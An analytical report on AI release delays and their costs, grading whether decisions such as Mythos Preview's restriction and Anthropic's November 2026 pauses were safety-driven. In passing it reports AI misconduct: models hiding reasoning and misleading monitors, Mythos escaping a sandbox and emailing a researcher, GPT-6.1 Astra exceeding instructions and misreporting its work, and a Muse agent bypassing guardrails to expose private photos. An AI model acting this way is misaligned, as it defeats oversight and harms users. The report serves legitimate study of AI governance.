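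Classifiers for hacking have the additional problem that offensive and defensive programming are hard to separate. During the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June, thezvi argued in *AI #173* that nobody can draw a precise line between them, because writing secure code well requires understanding how code fails. On this view, Anthropic must either let some attacks through or remove much of the model's ability to program. That is too pessimistic about particular techniques, since the classifier Anthropic added in July blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also impaired ordinary programming, as thezvi had predicted.

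Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic aim to balance safety, progress as IPOs near* reported in September that Anthropic had updated its Fable and Mythos models partly because customers had complained about how often the models refused requests. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to block fewer requests just as its models were becoming more dangerous without safeguards.

Anthropic appears to have published no figures for the November shortfall. Amodei did not say how many attacks the classifiers missed, how much legitimate work they blocked, or what rates would be acceptable. He also did not say whether the problem involved hacking, biology or both. A company has good reason not to describe the requests that get past its filters, but a target or an overall rate would give attackers little help, and Anthropic published the 99% figure in July.

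It is also unclear what changed after the summer. In August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement was conditional, so the release pause doesn't contradict it. But either the classifiers did worse or the new models were more capable than Anthropic had expected, and the company has not said which.

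### What employees told Axios

On November 24, six days before the essay, Axios cited more than two dozen people in reporting that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared some internal models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, these sources said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests.

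Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* quotes one researcher as saying that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

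More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and the companies' published replies did not deny the main claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". But the sources were anonymous, and the published accounts omit how often the models deceived anyone and how many employees at each company share the fears. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Their testimony would also help outsiders judge how serious the problem is.

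Anthropic had disclosed the training delay in its share prospectus in October, so bad publicity from the report can't explain the delay described in the essay. Bad publicity is harder to rule out as a reason for the release pause, which Anthropic seems not to have mentioned publicly before November 30. The spokesperson had said only that the company might hold models back.

The employees' fears also don't match the stated reason for the release pause. A misuse classifier is meant to stop people from getting dangerous help, while the employees worried about models that deceive their developers. Better classifiers might let Anthropic resume releases without making the models more honest. The limits on internal use and the alignment work before pretraining address the employees' concern more directly.

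### Why internal use is still risky

Anthropic's spokesperson also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping it internal prevents most misuse, because the public can't send it requests, but does much less to reduce the other dangers.

An internal model can act without permission while its developers are testing it, as several did in the summer. Axios notes that in Anthropic's incidents, the company had switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards for a test. A thief who copied an unreleased model's weights could also run it without Anthropic's classifiers.

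Companies also use their unreleased models for internal work. In an August risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, for longer tasks the models carried out on their own, and for generating data. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell, so it was not withheld for safety. But its use shows how much a company can rely on a model the public never sees. If such a model had a hidden fault, it might pass it on through the code it wrote or the data used to train its successor.

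Amodei's essay included a small measure against this danger. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. He called the rule an experiment and a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds a better successor without human involvement. Alignment, security and other safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research. Such research can be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

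### What the embedded evaluators could confirm

Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a new model, but not whether it restricted one internally or moved a training date. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, compares the problem with nuclear testing. The 1963 test ban covered atmospheric explosions, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground ones, which they couldn't. The article argues that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

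On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

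With that access, METR could probably confirm the original November date from planning documents and interviews. It could check who had been allowed to use the restricted model and for what. It may also be able to see how the misuse classifiers performed in Anthropic's tests. But it could not read customers' conversations, where successful attacks on the existing classifiers would show up.

Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower roles. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is due to test model safeguards, so its work is the most relevant to the release pause, but in October that partnership was still at an early stage. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic said evaluators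 would be able to verify that it was keeping its safety commitments. They can do that only if the commitments are specific. An evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had postponed its training run. It could confirm that the company was right to be "satisfied" in January only if Anthropic had written down what would satisfy it.

Some observers doubt that the arrangement is independent or large enough. The companies choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. thezvi praises the commitment but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six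 people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people probably cannot do a full audit, but they should be able to find out when a training run started.

After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) dates the finding to a few weeks before the essay. The finding supports Amodei's claim that development is speeding up, but it does not confirm any of the three decisions.

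### The objections, and Amodei's replies

**Anthropic's case for regulation.** Eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei published the three decisions alongside a proposed law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and let regulators block training or release when safeguards fall behind. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that such rules would let established companies with many lawyers write the terms and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also quotes his complaint that Amodei doesn't explain how to keep the regulators themselves in check.

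Amodei acknowledges the connection between the decisions and the proposal. He replies, as quoted by thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new rules. Those terms would burden Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that he simply wants rules that suit the company. They don't address Le Pogam's point about who would watch the regulators.

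Critics have made a broader version of this accusation for years. In a November 2025 interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that some of Anthropic's claims "just can be verified now", while others would depend on the future. Anthropic's claims about the release pause cannot yet be verified, because nobody outside the company has published a test of the classifiers.

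Tech Trenches finds the six-week delay unimpressive compared with the roughly four months for which Anthropic kept Mythos from the public earlier in the year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about earlier pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Amodei also estimated that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up about half of that lead.

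Both sides can cite METR's estimate. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, it loses as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in 12 weeks then. But people still have only six weeks to secure the weights and study the models, unless AI speeds up that work equally. The 14-day rule is easier to criticise as small, because 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone.

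Anthropic's rivals have kept releasing models. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest on November 18, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that each week a company holds back, its competitors can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model, so none wants to slow down first, even if all agree that a slowdown would be safer. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

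Amodei has two replies. One is the "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its competitors copy it to attract employees and customers. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which is some evidence that this works. But letting in a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a product, and no rival seems to have matched the release pause in the first days after the essay.

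He also replies that voluntary action isn't enough, so he wants a law that applies to every frontier developer. He still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. thezvi asks whether he would support a halt that included every relevant country. If so, his main objection to a halt is that rivals would continue, and if not, he needs a stronger argument that companies can build these systems safely.

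## Which delays can be shown to have been driven by safety

The seven cases include twelve decisions, and two of them can be shown to have been driven by safety. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI blocked GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for ordinary users that September. In both cases, outsiders can check that the danger was real, and no other known cause explains the decision as well as safety does. Safety may have driven several of the other decisions, but the developers published too little to show it.

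The table grades each decision on the four tests of timing, evidence, condition and rival explanation. "Unknown" means outsiders can't apply the test, either because the developer has published nothing they could use or because the delay hasn't ended.

| Decision | Timing | Evidence | Condition | No equally good rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release, 2019 | Met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
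| Claude, held back in 2022 | Unknown | Partly met | Unknown | Partly met |
| LaMDA, held back 2021–2023 | Met | Met | Not met | Partly met |
| Voice Engine, cloning restricted, 2024 | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| gpt-oss, first postponement, June 2025 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| gpt-oss, second postponement, July 2025 | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
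| Mythos Preview, limited access, April 2026 | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking abilities restricted, September 2026 | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved, September 2026 | Met | Unknown | Not met | Partly met |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases, November 2026 | Partly met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's limits on internal use, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not met | Unknown |
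| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Met | Partly met | Unknown | Partly met |

### Where the grades are open to dispute

No developer fully met the condition test. Several named a safeguard they wanted first, but none said how well it had to work. When Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June, Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The product fits her account, because Fable 5 blocks answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity and usually passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic did not say in April how confident it would need to be, so its grade is "partly met".

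A decision that does not fully meet its condition can still be verifiably safety-driven, because "safety-driven" describes why a delay began. For example, a company can delay a model because of a danger, then release it because of a competitor.

The top grades for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra on rival explanations are more open to challenge. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic let its partners use the model only for security work. OpenAI may have restricted Astra partly to avoid an order like the one the Commerce Department used to force Fable 5 off the market in June. But the government would have issued such an order because of the same hacking abilities, so this motive still depends on the danger. An unfinished product or a shortage of processors would have affected all of Astra's capabilities, yet OpenAI sold the ones it didn't restrict. Astra's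 grade covers only the restriction, not any delay to its launch.

Of the older cases, LaMDA has the best evidence that safety drove the delay. Google had warned about false and biased answers before anyone was pressing it to release a chatbot, and it published test results showing that its remedies did not fully solve these problems. LaMDA is not in the top group because Google also had a commercial reason to delay, which was to protect its advertising revenue.

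Anthropic says it delayed Claude to avoid starting a race. The evidence for that hazard comes from another company's product, ChatGPT, which prompted a "code red" at Google. That reaction was close to the race Anthropic describes, but nobody knows whether a chatbot from a company of about 50 people would have had the same effect. A stricter grader would mark Claude "not met" on timing, since no public document from 2022 gives the reason for the delay. "Unknown" seems fairer, because a company trying not to alert its rivals would not have published its reason.

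GPT-2 could also get a lower grade for evidence. In February 2019 OpenAI had sample outputs and concerns about misuse, but it had no test of misuse. Most of the evidence that raises the grade came later, most importantly the finding that researchers could fine-tune the model to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI had at least arranged for outsiders to look for such evidence. Voice Engine gets the same grade for a different reason. People were clearly using cloned voices for scams and political deception, but OpenAI published no test of how much its own model would help them.

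For the second gpt-oss postponement, OpenAI's tests placed the model below the High threshold in biology. That result is consistent with the stated ground, because Altman had said OpenAI needed time to test the model, not that it had found a danger. OpenAI used at least some of the time for testing, since it ran some of its comparisons after July 11. The June postponement is in the table mainly to check the grading. Datatechvibe's *OpenAI's o3-Pro Is Here; Open-Weights Model Delayed* (2025) quotes Altman attributing that delay to an unexpected research result, so a grading scheme that classed it as safety-driven would be too generous.

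GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, so OpenAI arguably never had a condition to meet. The case is rated "not met" because OpenAI cited a standard it hadn't published, then released a successor that was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

Anthropic's training delay is the best documented of the three November decisions, because the company disclosed it in its share prospectus. The release pause is rated only "partly met" on timing because Amodei didn't say when it began. The limits on internal use are rated "unknown" because they may have ended before he mentioned them.

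### Three decisions for comparison

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. At first people could use it in ChatGPT but not through the API. A common explanation is that OpenAI kept it out of the API while it studied persuasion, the use of AI to change what people believe or do.

OpenAI's *Deep research system card* doesn't support this explanation. In the persuasion section, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess the risk, because real influence campaigns also depend on how people personalise and distribute a message, but it didn't mention the API. It rated the model Medium for persuasion, and its rules at the time allowed it to deploy models with that rating.

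When people rated arguments by the model and by human writers, the model's had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of beating a randomly chosen human one. It did less well at manipulation. Playing a con artist against GPT-4o, it got a payment in 36% of conversations, and in another game it tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 24% of the time, compared with 62% for another OpenAI model, o3-mini. OpenAI thought deep research was poorly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, took a lot of computing power and had low usage limits. OpenAI didn't give persuasion in the card as a reason for withholding anything, though the worry would have made sense, since selling deep research through the API might have loosened those limits.

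OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) records another delay, a small staged release with a stated safety reason. OpenAI first offered deep research to Pro subscribers, then did more human and automated testing before giving it to more people. OpenAI later added the model to the API, as it announced in *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*. No known document connects that change to a finding about persuasion.

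The safety claim is clearer for Meta's Muse, though Meta postponed a product rather than a model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse is an agent built on Meta's models, while ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes it as a model. Muse can act in a person's email, calendar and payment apps, and a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user for approval.

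In a Reuters interview published on September 8, the day Muse launched, Meta's vice president of AI products, Vishal Shah, said the company had postponed an April release to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work had let it "hit the minimum bar". A week later, Zuckerberg wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's Telugu edition that Meta had waited "several months to focus on safety and security". Both men made these statements about five months after the decision, and neither said what the bar was.

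Paul saw internal posts from the week of the launch. In one, an employee reported that an agent had got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. The user had only asked it to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. The report supports Meta's reason for waiting but raises doubts about whether Meta waited long enough.

Muse also had faults unrelated to safety. It kept logging out Meta's chief technology officer, sometimes several times within a few minutes, and when an employee asked it to watch for scarce tickets, it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. If Muse was this unreliable in September, it was probably worse in April, so an unfinished product explains the delay about as well as safety does.

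The story also helped Zuckerberg argue that companies already have good reasons to take precautions by themselves. He pointed out that Meta had waited without asking its competitors to do the same. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*, he criticised companies that train more advanced models without releasing them. The two positions are consistent, since Meta did release Muse, but the criticism shows that he wasn't praising restraint in general.

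In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which could work with images, audio and video as well as text, but not in the European Union, "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It gave no safety reason. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out that Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, where data protection law was similar. Meta therefore seems to have objected more to how EU regulators might apply the law than to the law itself.

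Meta's plan to withhold the model from Europe would have made little sense as a safety measure. Meta was going to publish the model under an open licence elsewhere, so anyone in Europe who wanted to misuse it could have found a copy. The restriction mainly affected European companies that wanted to comply with the licence. When a company withholds a model from one jurisdiction but releases it everywhere else, legal risk is usually a better explanation than safety. Anthropic, by contrast, chose who could use Mythos Preview based on the software they had to defend.

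### Is "too dangerous to release" an advertisement?

When Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle". He compared the episode with GPT-2.

If these delays are advertisements, a company can be expected to publicize them and have something to sell. It would warn about the model's capabilities rather than its flaws, and offer impressive stories rather than results that others can check. It would also end the delay when it is ready to charge customers, even if its safeguards aren't ready.

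GPT-2 fits part of this description. OpenAI emailed journalists in advance and had striking samples but little evidence of danger. The computer scientist David Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, wrote that the gesture "felt like theater" because OpenAI had nothing at stake. But having no product to sell also weakens the case that OpenAI was advertising, although it may still have wanted to attract investors and recruits.

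The publicity explanation fits Voice Engine somewhat better. OpenAI published impressive samples, had just applied to trademark the name, and reported no tests of the danger. But it never followed the preview with a general sale, which an advertisement would have been meant to promote.

The claim is weaker for Mythos Preview, the case that revived it. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Bau wrote that the model differed from GPT-2 because its risk had already "materialized in the lab". He recounted how it had broken out of a sandbox and reached the open internet, which the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman discovered when it emailed him. That sandbox was presumably weaker than the up-to-date one that held the model in an outside test. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* also contrasted the two cases, noting that Anthropic had thousands of vulnerabilities as real evidence. Outsiders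 could confirm only a few of those in April, but even a few confirmed flaws in major software are much more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019.

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, but some doubted the most alarming claims. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic aimed to give defenders more time, though the article's headline warned that the real risks might already be out there. If so, restricting the model would have achieved less, but Anthropic's safety reasons could still have been sincere.

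After OpenAI withheld GPT-2, at least three other large companies withheld models and warned about misuse: Google with Imagen in 2022, Meta with Voicebox in 2023 and Microsoft with VALL-E 2 in 2024. Scientific American overlooked these decisions when it also wrote that no major developer had deemed a system too dangerous to release since GPT-2. That a science magazine missed them within a few years suggests that withholding a model is not a very reliable way to get attention.

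Marcus mainly complained that Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on" and then sold the model. But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell models of this class once it had suitable safeguards, so the June release doesn't show whether the company was sincere.

Other cases don't fit the claim well. Anthropic kept quiet about Claude in 2022 and benefited from the story only later. Google admitted that LaMDA gave false and unsafe answers, and OpenAI admitted that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. Such admissions are unlikely to impress customers in the way that a warning that a model could break into a bank may.

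It is harder to show that safety drove the November 2026 decisions. Amodei published them soon after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and he gave no figures for the classifiers. A remark that safeguards aren't good enough for "more capable models" also implies that the company has such models. People had already called his September essay a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. The newsletter writer Alberto mentioned this view but considered Amodei mostly honest, because Amodei had called for regulation long before he had the power to influence it. The training delay, which was already in the prospectus, is also hard to explain as advertising.

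Some of the disagreement comes from treating publicity as proof of a motive. The blogger Crawford, who thinks real concern and attention-seeking both played a part in the GPT-2 and Mythos cases, wrote that hype was "definitely part of the outcome". It was, but a sincere company would have got the same headlines, and would also have benefited from making any rival selling a similar model look careless. Attention-seeking therefore explains how companies announce their delays better than it explains why they delay.

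### Delays nobody announced, and delays needed anyway

Outsiders know about some of these decisions only by luck. Anthropic didn't mention the early version of Claude until 2023. TechCrunch learned of Voice Engine's abandoned March launch from a draft announcement. The public would probably not know about Anthropic's limits on internal use if Amodei hadn't mentioned them. A company that finds a danger, quietly postpones a model and fixes the problem may leave no public trace.

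Nobody can therefore calculate what share of all delays is due to safety, or which company is most willing to wait. The known cases are also a biased sample, because companies are more likely to announce a delay when they expect to benefit from the news. Delays that also serve as advertising will make up a larger share of the known cases than of all safety-driven delays.

A company also has a reason to cite safety for a delay it needed anyway, since doing so can earn it credit. Suppose companies postpone 100 models, 20 because of a danger and 80 because of ordinary problems such as bugs. If they announce all 20 safety delays and also describe 20 of the ordinary ones as safety delays, half of the announced safety delays are mislabelled, and readers can't tell which half from the announcements alone.

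Published test results help a great deal in distinguishing real safety delays from mislabelled ones. In an invented example, companies attribute 40 delays to safety, and 20 of those are real. If the companies release relevant test results for 15 of the real ones but only 3 of the mislabelled ones, then 15 of the 18 delays with results are real (about 83%), compared with 5 of the 22 without. This is why it is reasonable to doubt a company that publishes nothing, though doing so will sometimes be unfair.

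A company can delay a product for other reasons and still truthfully say that it spent the delay on safety. For example, if a product needs six more weeks because it keeps crashing, the company can test its security during that time. This may be what happened with Muse. Similarly, the gpt-oss comparisons that OpenAI ran after July 11 show how it used some of the extra time, but not why it decided to delay.

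### Documents that would settle the doubtful cases

Dated test results would settle several of the grades. For gpt-oss, OpenAI could list its safety tests with their dates, to show which were unfinished on July 11 and whether an earlier result had prompted the new tests. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it could publish the results it had before September 28 alongside those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, to show whether the shelved model was much worse than the two that OpenAI sold. Meta could do something similar with its April security review of Muse.

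Ordinary messages could be just as useful when the doubt is about motive. Amodei has called the decision to hold back Claude "well documented". If Anthropic published a memo from the summer of 2022 that gave fear of a race as the reason, Claude's grade for timing would change from "unknown" to "met". If the memo also said Anthropic would wait until another company had released a chatbot, Claude would meet the condition test too. For Voice Engine, the most useful document would be whatever OpenAI's managers wrote when they cancelled the March 7 launch.

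Release criteria are most convincing when the company sets them before it sees the results. OpenAI says it had internal biology thresholds for gpt-oss but hasn't published them. Anthropic could state what share of attacks its classifiers must stop, and how many legitimate requests they may block by mistake, for the current pause to end.

If a company fears that publishing such criteria would help attackers, it could publish a cryptographic hash of them, as Anthropic did for unrepaired software flaws, and release the criteria later. But a dishonest company could publish hashes of both a strict set and a lenient set, then reveal whichever one its model had passed. Giving the criteria to an outside evaluator at the start would prevent this.

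Evaluators can also check facts that a company would find hard to prove alone. METR's staff at Anthropic could report when the release pause began, which models it held up and what the classifier results were at the time. They would need to be free to publish unfavorable findings without the company's approval, which METR needed from OpenAI for its account of the gpt-oss review. It would also help if evaluators were present when the company made its decision, because anyone who arrives months later has to rely on the records the company chose to keep.

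## What the delays cost in revenue and standing

The cost of a delay is what the company would have earned by releasing the model on time, minus what it actually earned. Outsiders can see at most the actual earnings, and even the company can only estimate what it would have earned. Revenue can double during a delay and still be much lower than it would have been, or it can stall for reasons unrelated to the delay.

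### Lost sales, lost position and reputation

Lost sales are the easiest cost to estimate. Anthropic's run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $65 billion in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). If a delayed model would have raised this figure by 10% from the day it launched, the extra revenue would be $6.5 billion a year, and a six-week delay would forgo about $0.75 billion.

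The 10% is an assumption, and the estimate depends almost entirely on it. Lost revenue would be $0.15 billion if the model would have added 2%, and $2.25 billion if it would have added 30%. Lost profit would be smaller in each case because the company avoids the expense of running the model for those customers.

A delay can also weaken a company's market position if customers go to a competitor and stay there. If Anthropic permanently lost 1% of its revenue this way, the loss would be $650 million a year and would exceed the $0.75 billion in the example after 14 months. This loss is harder to detect because customers switch suppliers for many reasons.

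Delaying a model may make a company seem trustworthy, or it may make it seem slow or alarmist. Releasing a dangerous model can also be expensive. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors its brand and finances could suffer if it managed safety risks badly. A full estimate of a delay's cost would subtract the losses it prevented, but no developer has published one.

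### GPT-2, Claude and Google

OpenAI gave up almost no sales by withholding GPT-2, because it had no product to sell. The decision mainly brought it ridicule. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher, joked on Twitter that his lab had made an amazing breakthrough but would publish only its usual papers, in case the discovery fell into the wrong hands. The mockery doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI with investors. In July 2019, between the second and third stages of the release, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company.

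Amodei has called the decision to hold back Claude in 2022 "very commercially expensive", and NDTV quotes him as saying that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" because of it. ChatGPT's early growth shows how much Anthropic could have lost by waiting. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch.

By delaying, Anthropic probably lost a chance to lead the consumer market, but it could not have counted on matching OpenAI's success. It was still a tiny company and probably had too few servers for even a fraction of OpenAI's users. OpenAI had Microsoft's money and computers, and the demand still surprised it.

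Anthropic's later revenue makes the loss look smaller. Kahn's figures imply a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it rose to $65 billion the following summer. By late 2026 Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, largely because it led in selling programming and office tools to businesses. It may have concentrated on businesses partly because ChatGPT already had the consumer market. If so, the delay pushed it towards a better market. But an earlier launch might have given it both markets, so its success does not show that the delay did no commercial harm.

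On February 8, 2023, two days after Google announced Bard, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 8%, which took about $100 billion off the company's value. Some people attribute the fall to Google's decision to hold back its language model LaMDA, and that may explain part of it. Investors feared that Google had fallen behind Microsoft, which on February 7 had shown a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology.

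The immediate trigger for the fall in Alphabet's share price was a factual error in Bard's advertisement, which Google made while hurrying. If Google had launched a chatbot in 2021 or 2022, it might have embarrassed itself earlier. The fall also reflected investors' estimates of Alphabet's value rather than money the company lost, and by May the shares were trading above their previous price.

Losing staff probably hurt Google for longer. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had helped build LaMDA, left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's refusal to release their work had frustrated them. The newspaper also reported that in 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought both men back. Some of that money paid for the technology, and the two might have left anyway, but few of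 the costs in these cases are better documented.

### Voice Engine and gpt-oss

ElevenLabs sold voice cloning to the public while OpenAI did not, so ElevenLabs's revenue is a rough upper bound on what OpenAI gave up by withholding Voice Engine. ElevenLabs's chief executive reported annual recurring revenue of more than $330 million at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI had taken all of that, it would have added less than 1% to the $50 billion run rate OpenAI reached in September 2026.

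The real loss was probably much smaller. ElevenLabs also sells preset voices and dubbing, and OpenAI had planned to charge about a seventh of ElevenLabs' price. At that rate, the same amount of text would have brought OpenAI about $45 million a year. Lower prices might have attracted more customers and raised that figure, but it would have had to rise a great deal to matter to OpenAI.

OpenAI may have gained some standing from the Voice Engine preview. Slator quotes one commentator who called the model "a robot parrot from hell" and another who was impressed that it was already more than a year old, and took this as a hint that OpenAI had far more advanced technology in private.

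Delaying gpt-oss cost OpenAI hardly any direct revenue, because the weights were free. OpenAI risked losing programmers to other open models, particularly Chinese ones. But DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025, more than six months before gpt-oss, and OpenAI had published no open-weight language model since GPT-2. The 25 days between the safety postponement and the release added little to a gap of years. Programmers can also switch between open models fairly easily, so many of those who chose a Chinese model in July could try gpt-oss in August.

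OpenAI may have lost some attention by delaying gpt-oss. Several strong Chinese models came out in the meantime and competed with it for the interest of programmers and the press. There are no known figures for how many users OpenAI lost as a result.

### Anthropic's growth while it restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of over $30 billion in early April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview, and by May the figure had passed $47 billion. The company grew by more than half in under two months without selling its best model to the public. Its older models and programming tools were evidently enough to attract customers.

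This growth shows that Anthropic could afford the restriction, but the company may still have lost revenue. Suppose that general sales of Mythos Preview would have added 10% to an average run rate of $40 billion during the nine weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic would then have given up about $0.7 billion, too little to notice in a chart of such fast growth. The loss would be smaller if processors were scarce, since those running Mythos Preview could not have served other paying customers. Publicity about Mythos Preview may also have increased sales of older models.

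Quarterly revenue is no better a guide to what the delays cost. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German report for investors, gives $4.7 billion for the first quarter, $11.6 billion for the second and $17 billion for the third. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, when Anthropic withheld its best model for most of the quarter, and grew by 47% in the third, when Fable 5 was on sale.

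thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's October prospectus, attributes the slower growth to competition from GPT-6 Astra, disappointment with several Claude Opus models and the rule that Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data to help it catch attacks. The safeguards that allowed Anthropic to end the restriction therefore had a commercial cost of their own, which continued after the delay was over.

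Kahn reports that the US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June helped prompt the British government to study what would happen if the country lost access to American models. Foreign customers with the same concern may want a second supplier. Anthropic would lose that business, although it did not choose the suspension.

### OpenAI after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's sales stopped growing around the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says the company ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. People familiar with the matter blamed much of this on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. The headline of *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing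 debut* (Forlini, 2026) also links the slowdown to that model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so customers' reaction to it can explain only the last two weeks of the two months. OpenAI had planned to sell GPT-6.1 Astra from October but shelved it, and the lack of a new flagship may have contributed to the slow weeks before November 17. The Journal's account doesn't mention GPT-6.1 Astra, though, and Google and Anthropic both released new models in the same period.

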